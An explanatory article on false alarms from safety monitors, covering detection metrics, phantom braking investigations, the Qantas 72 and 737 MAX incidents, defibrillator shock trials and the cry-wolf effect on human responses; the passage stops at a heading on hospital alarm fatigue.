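# False alarms from safety monitors and when they can be verifiably avoided

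## Safety monitors and what counts as a false alarm

A safety monitor is a component that watches a machine, a human operator or an AI system and steps in when it predicts imminent harm. Depending on its design, it may issue a warning, refuse a command, substitute a safer one or shut the system down. A familiar example is automatic emergency braking, which detects an imminent collision and applies a car's brakes. Twenty carmakers have met a pledge to fit it to at least 95% of the cars, SUVs, pickups and vans up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's announcement *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

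Such a monitor can fail to respond when the car is heading for a crash, or brake hard when there is no danger. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 announcement from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers both problems. In preliminary tests, the agency found that current systems have difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It proposed moving the deadline for a stricter braking standard from 2029 to 2031 and asked the public for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

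### How a monitor works

Most designs split control into two parts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) is a tutorial on the scheme. A primary controller, which may be a human, an ordinary program or a neural network, proposes an action. A monitor checks the proposal against the current state of the system and passes it unaltered unless safety requires replacing it with a fallback action. (Other authors call the parts doer, checker and fallback.) This design is attractive because the safety argument does not depend on how the primary controller works. Engineers can analyse a fairly small part of the system and replace the controller later without redoing the analysis.

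When a car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped truck, its safety monitor repeats three steps many times a minute. First, it observes the distance to the truck and the car's speed through sensors. Then it judges whether the car has room to stop. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/2a metres, so this one needs 25 metres if it brakes strongly, at 8 metres per second squared. There is time if the truck is 60 metres away, but hardly any at 27 metres. Finally, if it has to, the monitor acts by warning the driver with a chime, blocking the accelerator pedal, or taking over and braking. The US federal standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a warning that the driver can see and hear, and then automatic braking, at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h when another vehicle is in the way.

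The judging step has to be a forecast, because a monitor that waited for the harm itself would be useless. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The states from which some action can still keep the car safe indefinitely form its viability kernel. How close to the edge of that set a monitor can safely wait is a separate question. A hazard is a situation that will lead to the specified harm unless someone or something acts. A false alarm is one the monitor raises when no hazard is present.

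### Counting the outcomes

Each check the monitor makes ends in one of four ways.

| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor raises an alarm** | True alarm | False alarm |
| **Monitor stays silent** | Missed hazard | Correct silence |

An alarm that comes too late to help belongs with the missed hazards. Three ratios follow from the table:

- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences), the share of safe cases in which the monitor raises an alarm.
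- Miss rate = missed hazards ÷ (missed hazards + true alarms), the share of hazards that get past it.
- Precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms), the share of alarms that are worth believing.

Statisticians often report the complements instead. Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate, and sensitivity is one minus the miss rate.

Neither a monitor's missed-hazard rate nor its false-alarm rate is very informative alone. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for monitoring autonomous cars, points out that a monitor that never lets the car move will never miss a hazard, and one that never prevents a collision will never raise a false alarm. Real monitors fall between these extremes, usually at a threshold that someone chose.

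For the same reason, a log has to record false alarms and missed hazards separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, imagine a car monitor that makes 50,000 checks, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log records only "four errors", the same entry would fit a much worse monitor that missed four hazards. They show that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions about reliability, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

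When hazards are rare, a monitor can have low precision even if it seldom raises a false alarm in safe cases. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000,000 checks, and 100 of them involve a real hazard. It catches 99% of the hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the 999,900 safe cases. That gives 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 99 out of roughly 1,099, or 9%.

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false when the base rate is low, meaning that hazards are rare among all the cases it checks. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system that seldom sounds in safe conditions will be wrong most of the times it sounds.

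In this example, precision depends much more on the false-alarm rate and how common hazards are than on the detection rate. Catching all 100 hazards would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 50%, and so would using the same monitor where hazards are ten times as common. Precision measured on a test track full of staged near-crashes is therefore a poor guide to the monitor's precision in the same car on an ordinary commute.

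Overall accuracy is misleading here because a disconnected monitor, which never raises an alarm, would be right in 99.99% of these checks, and the working monitor in 99.90%. Salako and Muhammad caution that the ROC curve, which plots the share of hazards caught against the false-alarm rate, can also mislead when one kind of case is this rare.

A false-alarm rate is close to meaningless without a unit, such as per check, per braking event or per hour, and rates in different units cannot be compared directly. If the monitor runs ten times a second, a million checks take about 28 hours of driving, and 1,000 false alarms in that time is about 36 an hour, more than drivers would accept. In practice, however, errors come in runs. A phantom obstacle that lasts two seconds produces twenty false checks but probably makes the car brake only once. Salako and Muhammad count every time the monitor has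 to decide, and they concede that successive decisions may depend on one another.

### Where needless interventions come from

An intervention can be needless even when the alarm behind it was true. A needless intervention is a fallback action taken when the primary controller would have stayed safe without it. If the driver has seen the truck and is already moving a foot to the brake, the situation is still a hazard because someone has to act, but the monitor prevents nothing by braking half a second earlier. With the driver asleep, the same approach would have ended in a crash without the monitor, so whether braking was needless depends partly on the driver.

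Designers of monitors for human operators avoid this problem by defining a standard operator. Hobbs and colleagues describe the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which pulls the aircraft up if it is about to fly into terrain. Its designers do not count a recovery as a nuisance if an aware pilot would already have pulled up by then.

A safety monitor can make a car brake unnecessarily for three reasons. First, its sensors may report an obstacle on an empty road, so the car brakes because of a false reading even though the monitor's later steps are correct. Second, the monitor may detect a real obstacle but predict too cautiously. For example, it may brake for a parked van that the car would have passed with a metre to spare, because it allows for a wider swerve than any driver would make. Third, its rule may not distinguish harmful collisions from harmless ones. If a paper bag blows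 into the lane, the monitor may detect it and correctly predict that the car will hit it, then brake because its rule applies to any object in the path.

The federal braking standard includes two tests for false alarms, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives towards a 25-millimetre-thick steel trench plate, the kind road crews lay over a hole, which lies flat on the surface. In the other, it drives through a 4.5-metre gap between two stationary cars. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to what the driver's own braking would produce. The gap mainly tests for over-cautious prediction, since the cars are real and the path between them is clear. The plate could reveal a fault in perception, if the monitor mistakes it for an obstacle, or in the rule, if the monitor recognises the plate and brakes anyway. Passing both tests shows that a car can ignore a plate and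 a gap in daylight on a dry track, but two scenes are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

*Flightcrew Alerting* (FAA, 2010), the US aviation regulator's guidance on cockpit warnings, distinguishes false alerts from nuisance alerts. A false alert is caused by a failure of the alerting system, including its sensor. A nuisance alert is inappropriate or unnecessary for the situation, even though the system is "functioning as designed". Under these definitions, the paper bag would cause a nuisance alert, and a broken radar would cause false ones. An alert from a working radar that misreads a steel plate doesn't fit clearly into either category. Most engineers use "false alarm" more broadly than the FAA uses "false alert", to mean any alarm without a hazard, whatever the cause.

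False alarms with different causes need different repairs. If a car brakes for paper bags because its rule requires it to, a better sensor won't help. Rewriting the rule also won't prevent alarms that occur because the sensor detects objects that aren't there.

### The outcome nobody observes

Suppose the monitor brakes the car, which stops safely three metres short of a pedestrian at the kerb. The safe stop doesn't show whether the alarm was false, because true and false alarms can both end this way. If the monitor had done nothing, the pedestrian might have stepped out, or the driver might have braked. We can't tell which, because we can't observe the same drive without the monitor's intervention.

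Salako and Muhammad work through how an assessor should label such cases, using the example of a monitor in an automated car that responds to each proposed movement with "allow" or "intervene". The right response is "intervene" exactly when continuing with the proposed movement would have violated a safety condition fixed in advance. If the monitor allows the movement and nothing later interferes, the recording of what happened next shows whether that was right. If it intervenes, the assessor has to use data logged before the brakes came on to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

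Their invented log shows how little a true alarm and a false alarm can differ. In one entry the car is travelling at 14.9 metres per second, 23.1 metres from an object and closing on it at 7.5 metres per second. The monitor intervenes, and the reconstruction finds that carrying on would have been unsafe, so this is a true alarm. In the next entry the speed is 14.8, the distance 22.4 and the closing speed 7.3. The monitor intervenes again, but the reconstruction finds that carrying on would have been safe, so this is a false alarm. Two entries later, at 20.9 metres, the monitor allows the movement, and the record of what followed shows that it should not have. This last label is based on observation, whereas the first two depend on a model of how the car and everyone around it would have behaved.

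Missed hazards are therefore easier to document than false interventions. They tend to show up in the record as crashes or near-crashes, while false interventions have to be inferred, so published counts of them include any errors in the reconstruction. Salako and Muhammad accept that counterfactual simulation depends on its model and may not be definitive, but their statistics assume that the labels are right.

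They also require the labelling rule to be independent of the monitor's own score. If engineers judge each alarm by the forecast that triggered it, no alarm will be labelled false.

Engineers can partly check for false alarms by running a monitor without letting it intervene and comparing its alarms with what followed, but the monitor then protects nobody. In simulation, they can see what happens both with and without an intervention. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restores a simulated robot to an earlier moment in its run and repeatedly continues from there under different responses. Runs from the same moment can end differently even under the same response, so "would have crashed" often means "had some probability of crashing", and whoever counts the false alarms has to decide how large a risk counts as a hazard.

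### What a proof can cover

Several methods for avoiding false alarms rely on verification, which here means a mathematical proof, often checked by computer, that a system or a model of it has a stated property. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, or checking whether engineers built the system right, from validation, or checking whether they built the right system.

*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people, with a computer-checked theorem about how severely it intervenes. The monitor's policy lists the permitted actions for each level of risk, and its designers rank all actions by severity. The theorem shows that, in every configuration and state, the monitor selects an action no more severe than any other the policy permits there. This guarantee is "relative to the formalized policy and action ordering", so if the policy permits only a full stop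 where slowing down would have been enough, the robot will stop needlessly without violating the theorem.

The same is true of the car. Suppose engineers prove that the monitor brakes only when the distance to an obstacle is no more than v²/2a plus a small margin. If a sensor falsely reports a truck at 20 metres, the monitor will brake on an empty road. This is consistent with the proof, which is about the distance the monitor receives, not whether a truck is there. Every such proof is about a model and its assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues write that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that significant deviations invalidate the guarantees.

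One response is to prove the property for a range of conditions. This can reduce missed hazards but make false alarms worse. On ice, the car's maximum deceleration might fall from 8 metres per second squared to 2, so at 20 metres per second it would need 100 metres to stop instead of 25. A monitor that cannot distinguish ice from dry road, and must be safe on both, has to start braking at 100 metres everywhere, which is 75 metres too soon on a dry road.

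## When a needless intervention causes harm

When a cautious monitor stops a machine too soon, the harm depends on the machine and where it is operating. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can often stop harmlessly, so its monitor can stop it whenever safety is in doubt. Stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway can be dangerous, and a monitor on an airliner at 37,000 feet cannot use stopping as a fallback.

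Every fallback action carries some risk. The risk is worth taking when it replaces a greater one, as when a driver brakes for a pedestrian even though the car behind may not stop in time. In a false alarm there is no greater risk to replace, so the fallback action only adds danger to a safe situation.

Let c be the expected harm of the fallback action itself, h the expected harm of a hazard that nobody deals with, and q the monitor's precision. Suppose, generously, that the action always averts the hazard. Then ignoring an alarm causes an average harm of qh and acting on it causes an average harm of c, so acting does less harm only when c < qh.

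Comparing the harm of intervening, c, with the harm of the accident, h, is enough only if every alarm is true. Hard braking is less harmful than ramming a stopped truck, but with the 9% precision of the monitor in the earlier example, it has to be less than 9% as harmful, or the monitor does more harm than good. A designer can meet this condition by reducing false alarms, which raises the precision q, or by choosing a gentler fallback action, which lowers c.

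### Phantom braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car slows sharply for no obstacle they can see. Most of the danger is that the vehicle behind will hit the car. If the car slows by Δv and the driver behind brakes in exactly the same way t seconds later, the gap between them will have shrunk by Δv × t once both have finished braking.

If a car brakes from 30 metres per second (108 km/h) to a full stop, a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 45 metres to avoid a collision. A driver following one second behind has only 30 metres, and hits the car. If the first car slows by only 9 metres per second (about 20 mph), the gap shrinks by 13.5 metres, leaving the same driver 16.5 metres.

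In June 2026 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed a four-year inquiry into a milder case, unexpected braking, that covered 695,000 Teslas. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped nor left their lanes. The agency found no crashes or injuries among 25,900 reports. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

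The braking in these cars came from adaptive cruise control, which is a primary controller, so it was not strictly a false alarm from a safety monitor. NHTSA treats adaptive cruise control as distinct from automatic emergency braking, which runs in the background as a monitor. The case is good evidence of how needless slowing affects traffic, but we can learn little from it about how often emergency braking activates needlessly.

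Hyundai's May 2026 recall of 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles concerns the monitor itself. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the carmaker attributes early braking to camera software that it had "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes. The system reacted too strongly to how close objects in front were, which suggests over-cautious prediction rather than detection of objects that weren't there. Hyundai began investigating in January 2025 after an owner's complaint, and its staff first reproduced the fault on one of their own cars in June. The remedy is new software with timing and distances closer to what drivers expect.

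In a larger case, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into the Honda CR-V and Accord in April 2024, which by then covered around 3 million vehicles (Carrier Management, 2024). Honda suggested that some customers might not understand the system's limits. Many owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal operation.

| Vehicles | Reports | Crashes reported | Crashes per 1,000 reports |
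|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–26 | 376 | 4 | 11 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | 2,876 | 47 | 16 |

The Hyundai crashes allegedly caused four injuries, and the Honda total includes 93 incidents with injuries. NHTSA opened a similar analysis of the Honda Insight and Passport after 475 reports, which included three alleged crashes and eight people hurt.

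The number of reports is a poor guide to how often a car brakes needlessly. Some drivers may not report a brief jolt, others may blame the car for their own braking, and NHTSA noticed that Tesla complaints rose around recalls and news stories. The difference in crashes is harder to explain this way, and it fits the arithmetic of the shrinking gap.

Needless braking by heavy trucks is worrying because a truck stopped on a fast road endangers other traffic. NHTSA began investigating Freightliner's Cascadia after 18 complaints, some of which described the truck braking fully to a stop in the travel lane with no warning and no obstacle. In October 2025 the agency upgraded the inquiry to cover an estimated 250,000 trucks, and NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes the unexpected stop as "a hazard to other motorists". The case was still open in April 2026, when NHTSA's *Information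 Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) gave the number of reports as 32.

### The French complaint

Eleven motorists in France filed a complaint over phantom braking in summer 2026, according to The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’*. Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (2026) reports that the drivers are bringing a group action before the court in Aix-en-Provence. One of them, Marie-Christine Pereira, says her Ford Focus braked violently at about 100 km/h on a motorway, with her children on board, and veered towards the safety barrier. Her insurer held her responsible. Another driver, who is not described as a plaintiff, told The Connexion that his new Cupra had twice stopped on a motorway and that nobody could find a fault or a recorded event in its systems.

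These are drivers' own accounts, and they are hard to test when the car keeps no record of what its monitor detected. A Ms Peyrache's car braked to a halt near Lyon on a clear day, and another car ran into it. She told The Connexion that the police had asked for a technical appraisal but the prosecutor's office had declined. Her appeal for similar stories drew more than 600 replies. A question to the government at the Assemblée nationale, which probably refers to the same crash, also raises the problem of proof.

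The state's market-surveillance service for vehicles has run technical investigations into the reports since August 2025, according to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*. It now also gathers cases through a public questionnaire, according to the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*. In August 2026 the investigations were still under way and manufacturers disputed that there was any widespread defect, according to The Connexion's *French driving updates*. On 1 September a drivers' association, the Ligue de Défense des Conducteurs, attacked the government's slowness, as Breizh-Info's *Freinages fantômes* (2026) reported.

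### What the same brakes prevent

These harms must be weighed against the large benefit of automatic emergency braking. The best recent estimate comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share equipment data so that analysts can match it with police crash reports. Its study covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, according to NHTSA's summary. The reduction grew from 46% in model years 2015–2017 to 52% in 2021–2023. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* reports a much smaller reduction, 9%, in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle.

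A rough calculation suggests that automatic braking prevents more crashes than it causes. If, without it, one in 500 of the 3 million Hondas would run into the vehicle ahead in a given year, there would be 6,000 such crashes, of which the system would prevent about 2,900. The inquiry had collected 47 alleged crashes over several years. Even if drivers reported only one crash in twenty, the true total would be 940. The one-in-500 figure is an assumption, but it would have to be much too high to reverse the result.

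The comparison has a gap because a car that brakes needlessly tends to be the one hit from behind. Any study that counts only cars that ran into the vehicle ahead will leave such crashes out.

Automatic brakes probably save far more people than they hurt, and a driver would be unwise to want them gone. That doesn't excuse every needless stop, because a system that prevented the same crashes with fewer needless stops would be better. When an eight-year class action over such stops reached trial, Honda's lawyers told the jury that a perfect system is impossible and that imperfection is not a legal defect. The jury found for Honda, as the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* reported in April 2026. The verdict concerns liability for certain models in certain states, not where engineers should set the threshold for braking.

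### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising from Singapore to Perth when its flight computers twice pushed the nose down to correct a problem that did not exist. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the false alarm almost second by second.

The computers were monitoring the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the A330's computers can lower the nose regardless of what the pilots or the autopilot are doing. This protection is a full safety monitor, with a forecast, a threshold and a fallback action.

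At 04:40:26 Universal Time, one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending bursts of wrong values, or spikes. It often attached one measurement's value to another's label. It passed on false angles of attack as valid data. The autopilot soon disconnected, and the crew began to receive a stream of mostly spurious warnings.

The designers had foreseen that a unit might fail, so the computers compared all three. As long as the three agreed, the computers used the average of the first two. If one of those two strayed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead of the current readings. This filter worked very well against a single spike. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the hold ended, the computers could treat it as a valid reading.

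That happened at 04:42:27. A pilots' forum thread, *Airbus Alpha protect details* (2010), relays that the command combined four degrees from the protection against high angles of attack with six from a separate function that counters pitching up. The total was close to the worst case the software allowed. The command lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet, and almost everyone not strapped in hit the ceiling.

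A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew could not rule out a third, so they diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed at 05:32. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened, and people not wearing belts fared much worse.

The case is unsettling because the monitor was so good. The ATSB knew of no other occasion in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s when this flaw had pushed an aircraft's nose down. The air data fault had appeared three times in 128 million hours of operation, including an earlier occurrence on the same unit in 2006 that caused no upset. That rate met the certification requirement for a failure of this severity. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests in the early 1990s had missed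 the flaw because nobody had fully considered what a rapid series of spikes would do. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

A monitor that very rarely gives false alarms can therefore still be harmful when each one can injure a cabin full of people. This flight alone doesn't show the protection's value, because the protection also acts on the rare occasions when an A330 really does approach a stall.

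### The Boeing 737 MAX

Ten years later, a different nose-down system caused far more harm. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a false angle-of-attack reading triggered the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software, which tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose. The pilots trimmed the nose up, and the software pushed it back down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

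MCAS worked like a safety monitor in that it compared a measurement with a threshold and acted without a request from the pilots. But Boeing added it to address a change in handling. The MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward than those on older 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, and MCAS kept the controls feeling the way certification rules require. Boeing did not present it as a guard against stalling.

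That label may have mattered, because Boeing did not build the software like a guard. The original version relied on one sensor at a time, while the A330 compared three, and Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within seconds. The software could also activate repeatedly. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, acts once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. Any component that can override the operator based on a forecast needs the same false-alarm analysis as a guard, whatever engineers call it.

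### Shocks for the wrong rhythm

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart's rhythm through electrodes. If the lower chambers race or quiver so badly that they stop pumping, it delivers an electric shock to restore a normal rhythm. The worst of these rhythms kill within minutes if untreated, so doctors used to set the devices to shock quickly. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* describes how it gradually became clear that this caused unnecessary shocks.

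Some defibrillator shocks are false alarms. Doctors call a shock inappropriate when it responds to a rhythm the device is not meant to treat, usually a fast rhythm that starts in the upper chambers of the heart. Such rhythms caused more than 80% of the inappropriate shocks in MADIT II, an earlier defibrillator trial, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. Other shocks follow a true alarm, a fast rhythm in the lower chambers, but are still needless. Many of these rhythms end on their own, and others can be stopped with a short burst of rapid pacing, which is much gentler than a shock.

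Besides causing pain, a needless shock from an implanted defibrillator can weaken the heart muscle, provoke a new rhythm disturbance or lead to a clot. In MADIT II, patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death, but this comparison can't show that the shocks caused the extra deaths. Patients with abnormal rhythms in the heart's upper chambers, which can trigger inappropriate shocks, are often sicker to begin with and would have died more often anyway.

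To find out, doctors had to assign device settings at random. The MADIT-RIT trial did so with 1,500 patients in three groups:

- Conventional settings treated rhythms from 170 beats per minute upwards, after a delay of no more than 2.5 seconds.
- High-rate settings ignored everything below 200 beats per minute, and acted above that after 2.5 seconds.
- Delayed settings kept the lower limit of 170 but waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats per minute, and 12 seconds at 200 to 249.

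Both new settings made the monitor less likely to intervene, one by raising its threshold and the other by adding a delay. At any given time, the rate of inappropriate treatment in the high-rate group was about a fifth of that under conventional settings (hazard ratio 0.21). *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports a hazard ratio of 0.45 for death from any cause in this group. The delayed settings also cut inappropriate treatment sharply, but their effect on deaths was less certain.

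This is about as direct as evidence on needless interventions gets. Randomisation made the groups comparable, so nobody had to reconstruct what would have happened to a given patient without a shock. Patients whose monitors intervened less did better, but the reason is unclear. Fewer shocks may have spared the heart muscle, but pacing also fell. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because few patients died.

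Later work mostly supports settings that make the device wait longer before it intervenes. The ADVANCE III trial compared devices that reacted when 18 of the last 24 heartbeats were too fast with devices that waited for 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats per minute, those thresholds take roughly five and nine seconds to reach. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports fewer inappropriate shocks with the longer wait and no increase in fainting.

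In a registry that preceded MADIT-RIT, doctors went further, setting more than 500 devices to act only above 220 beats per minute. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports that 2% of these patients received inappropriate treatment each year and that no deaths were attributed to the settings. The registry had no randomised comparison group, so this evidence is weaker. Better settings also reach patients slowly. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* points out that many more people carry devices that doctors set up before these trials than receive a new one each year.

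The newest argument concerns appropriate shocks. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*, a review from October 2026, objects to counting each one as a life saved. Stopping a dangerous rhythm shows that the device works, but it "does not demonstrate that death would otherwise have occurred", since the rhythm might have stopped by itself. The same caution applies to a carmaker that counts every emergency stop as a crash avoided.

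### What decides the harm

An action does less damage if someone can undo it and has time to do so. A Tesla driver who felt the car slow down pressed the accelerator and drove on. A shock can't be undone. The A330's crew soon returned the aircraft to 37,000 feet after its dive, but they couldn't undo the harm to passengers who had hit the ceiling. Pilots could reverse each MCAS push and did reverse several, but this didn't help in the end because the software kept pushing.

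Speed matters for the same reason, because a fallback action that takes effect within two seconds leaves no time for a person to object or for the monitor to check again. How much delay is safe depends on the hazard. The ICD can wait 60 seconds before treating a moderately fast rhythm because the patient can usually tolerate it for that long, and the rhythm often ends on its own in that time. A car approaching a stopped truck at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in two seconds, so there may be no time for a second check.

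A needless intervention can also harm people who never chose the monitor. An ICD's needless shock mainly harms the patient it protects, who can at least weigh the risk with a doctor, but a car's needless stop on a motorway also endangers whoever is behind. Caradisiac's *Les freinages fantômes* (2026) describes motorcyclists as especially exposed, and they gain little from the braking system of the car in front. A designer's estimate of c should include the injuries of people outside the car, although these may never appear in the carmaker's own complaint files.

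This favours a graded response when the hazard leaves time for one. An ICD can try pacing before it shocks, and a car can sound a warning and brake lightly before it brakes hard. The mild step does little harm if the alarm is false, and the monitor may detect the error before it takes the harsh step. The drawback is that the mild step uses up some of the time available to respond to a real hazard.

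## How false alarms change the people who receive them

Many safety monitors only give a warning, and a person has to act on it. When a heart monitor beeps, a nurse has to come to the bed, and when a collision warning chimes, the driver has to brake. A false alarm from such a monitor may do no harm at the time, but it can change how the person responds to the next alarm.

When a monitor has low precision, most of its alarms are false, and the people who hear them learn to distrust it and start responding slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Some of the neglected alarms are true, so a hazard that the monitor detected in time still leads to an accident.

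Any step in this chain may fail to happen. People may not notice that the alarms were false, or may notice and respond anyway because ignoring a true one would do so much harm. They may respond late but still in time, or they may have spotted the hazard before the alarm sounded. So the effect has to be measured, and the results differ a lot between settings.

### Compliance and reliance

People can depend on a monitor in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define reliance, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, as the tendency not to act as long as no alarm sounds. A nurse complies by going to the bed at every beep and relies on the monitor by doing paperwork while it is quiet.

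Meyer had argued earlier that compliance and reliance should respond to different errors. Compliance with alarms should depend on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, while reliance on the monitor's silence should depend on the share of silences that are correct. If a monitor often raises false alarms but never misses a hazard, its user has good reason to double-check the alarms and no reason to worry when it is quiet.

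Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students doing two tasks at once. They used a joystick to track a drifting target in the upper half of a screen. They also watched a gauge in the lower half, made deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key if its value left a permitted range. One group worked unaided. The other three groups each had a monitor that gave a one-word spoken alert when it detected a failure, and the experimenters told them in advance whether the monitor was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure.

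| Monitor | Failures flagged | False alarms | Average time to report a failure | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |

A higher detection score means people were better at telling failures from normal readings. The monitor in the last row flagged every failure, yet its users took more than twice as long to report one as people with no monitor. They also agreed with about a third of its false alarms.

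Meyer's prediction held for compliance. After a true alarm, users of the false-alarm-prone monitor took 1.69 seconds to respond, against 0.41 seconds with the perfect monitor and 0.37 with the miss-prone one. The prediction failed for reliance, because users of the false-alarm-prone monitor tracked the target worse than users of the perfect one even before any alarm had sounded, although its silence was always correct. They were apparently checking the gauge unnecessarily. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may come to see the whole monitor as error-prone. The constant spoken alerts may also have distracted users.

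The agreement rates also show that users of the false-alarm-prone monitor left slightly more failures unreported than users of the miss-prone one. The false-alarm-prone monitor flagged every failure, and students reported 93% of them. The miss-prone monitor flagged only a fifth of the failures, but its users reported all of those and 95% of the rest, or 96% overall.

That gap is small, and with about eight students in each group it could easily be due to chance. The miss-prone monitor also had a big advantage in this set-up because its users could read the gauge themselves, a check that someone asleep in a house with a faulty smoke detector doesn't have. Still, the false-alarm-prone monitor's precision was 56%, much higher than that of many monitors in daily use.

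### When people stop responding

The students in that experiment mostly slowed down. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on when people ignore alarms altogether, with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. In the first, 56 students did mental arithmetic while deciding whether to send containers of product back for rework. Everyone had the same monitor, which flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. The experimenters changed only how common bad containers were, from roughly 5% to 82%, which raised the monitor's precision from 10% to 90%.

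By the second half of the experiment, participants acted on almost every alarm when precision was 70% or 90%, but on only about 16% of alarms when it was 10%. Since they could not tell true alarms from false ones, they probably acted on both at about the same rate. If so, a monitor that detected 80% of the bad containers would have led participants to rework only about 13% of them.

Individual responses varied widely around the averages. Of the 35 participants whose monitor had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 responded to some and not others, and three responded to nearly all.

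Ignoring the alarms was sensible here. Participants lost two points for either reworking a good container or passing a bad one, so acting on an alarm that was probably false lost points on average. It also took time away from the arithmetic, and the groups with low-precision monitors completed more arithmetic. In a hospital, ignoring a true alarm does far more harm than walking to the bed for a false one, so staff should be willing to answer alarms at much lower precision than these students were.

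In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against other data, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It stayed small in the third, when checking took more effort, but in the fourth it depended on how much other work participants had. This suggests that designers can greatly reduce the effect without removing any false alarms, by showing the evidence behind each alarm. This may not help much if people are too busy to look.

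Drivers have little time to check a warning, and the evidence on how false alarms affect them is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants watching road scenes ignored warning sounds whether the sounds were fairly reliable or not. Some of the simulator studies it reviews found that false alarms made drivers comply less, while others found that compliance was about the same at different false-alarm rates. One found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

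### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

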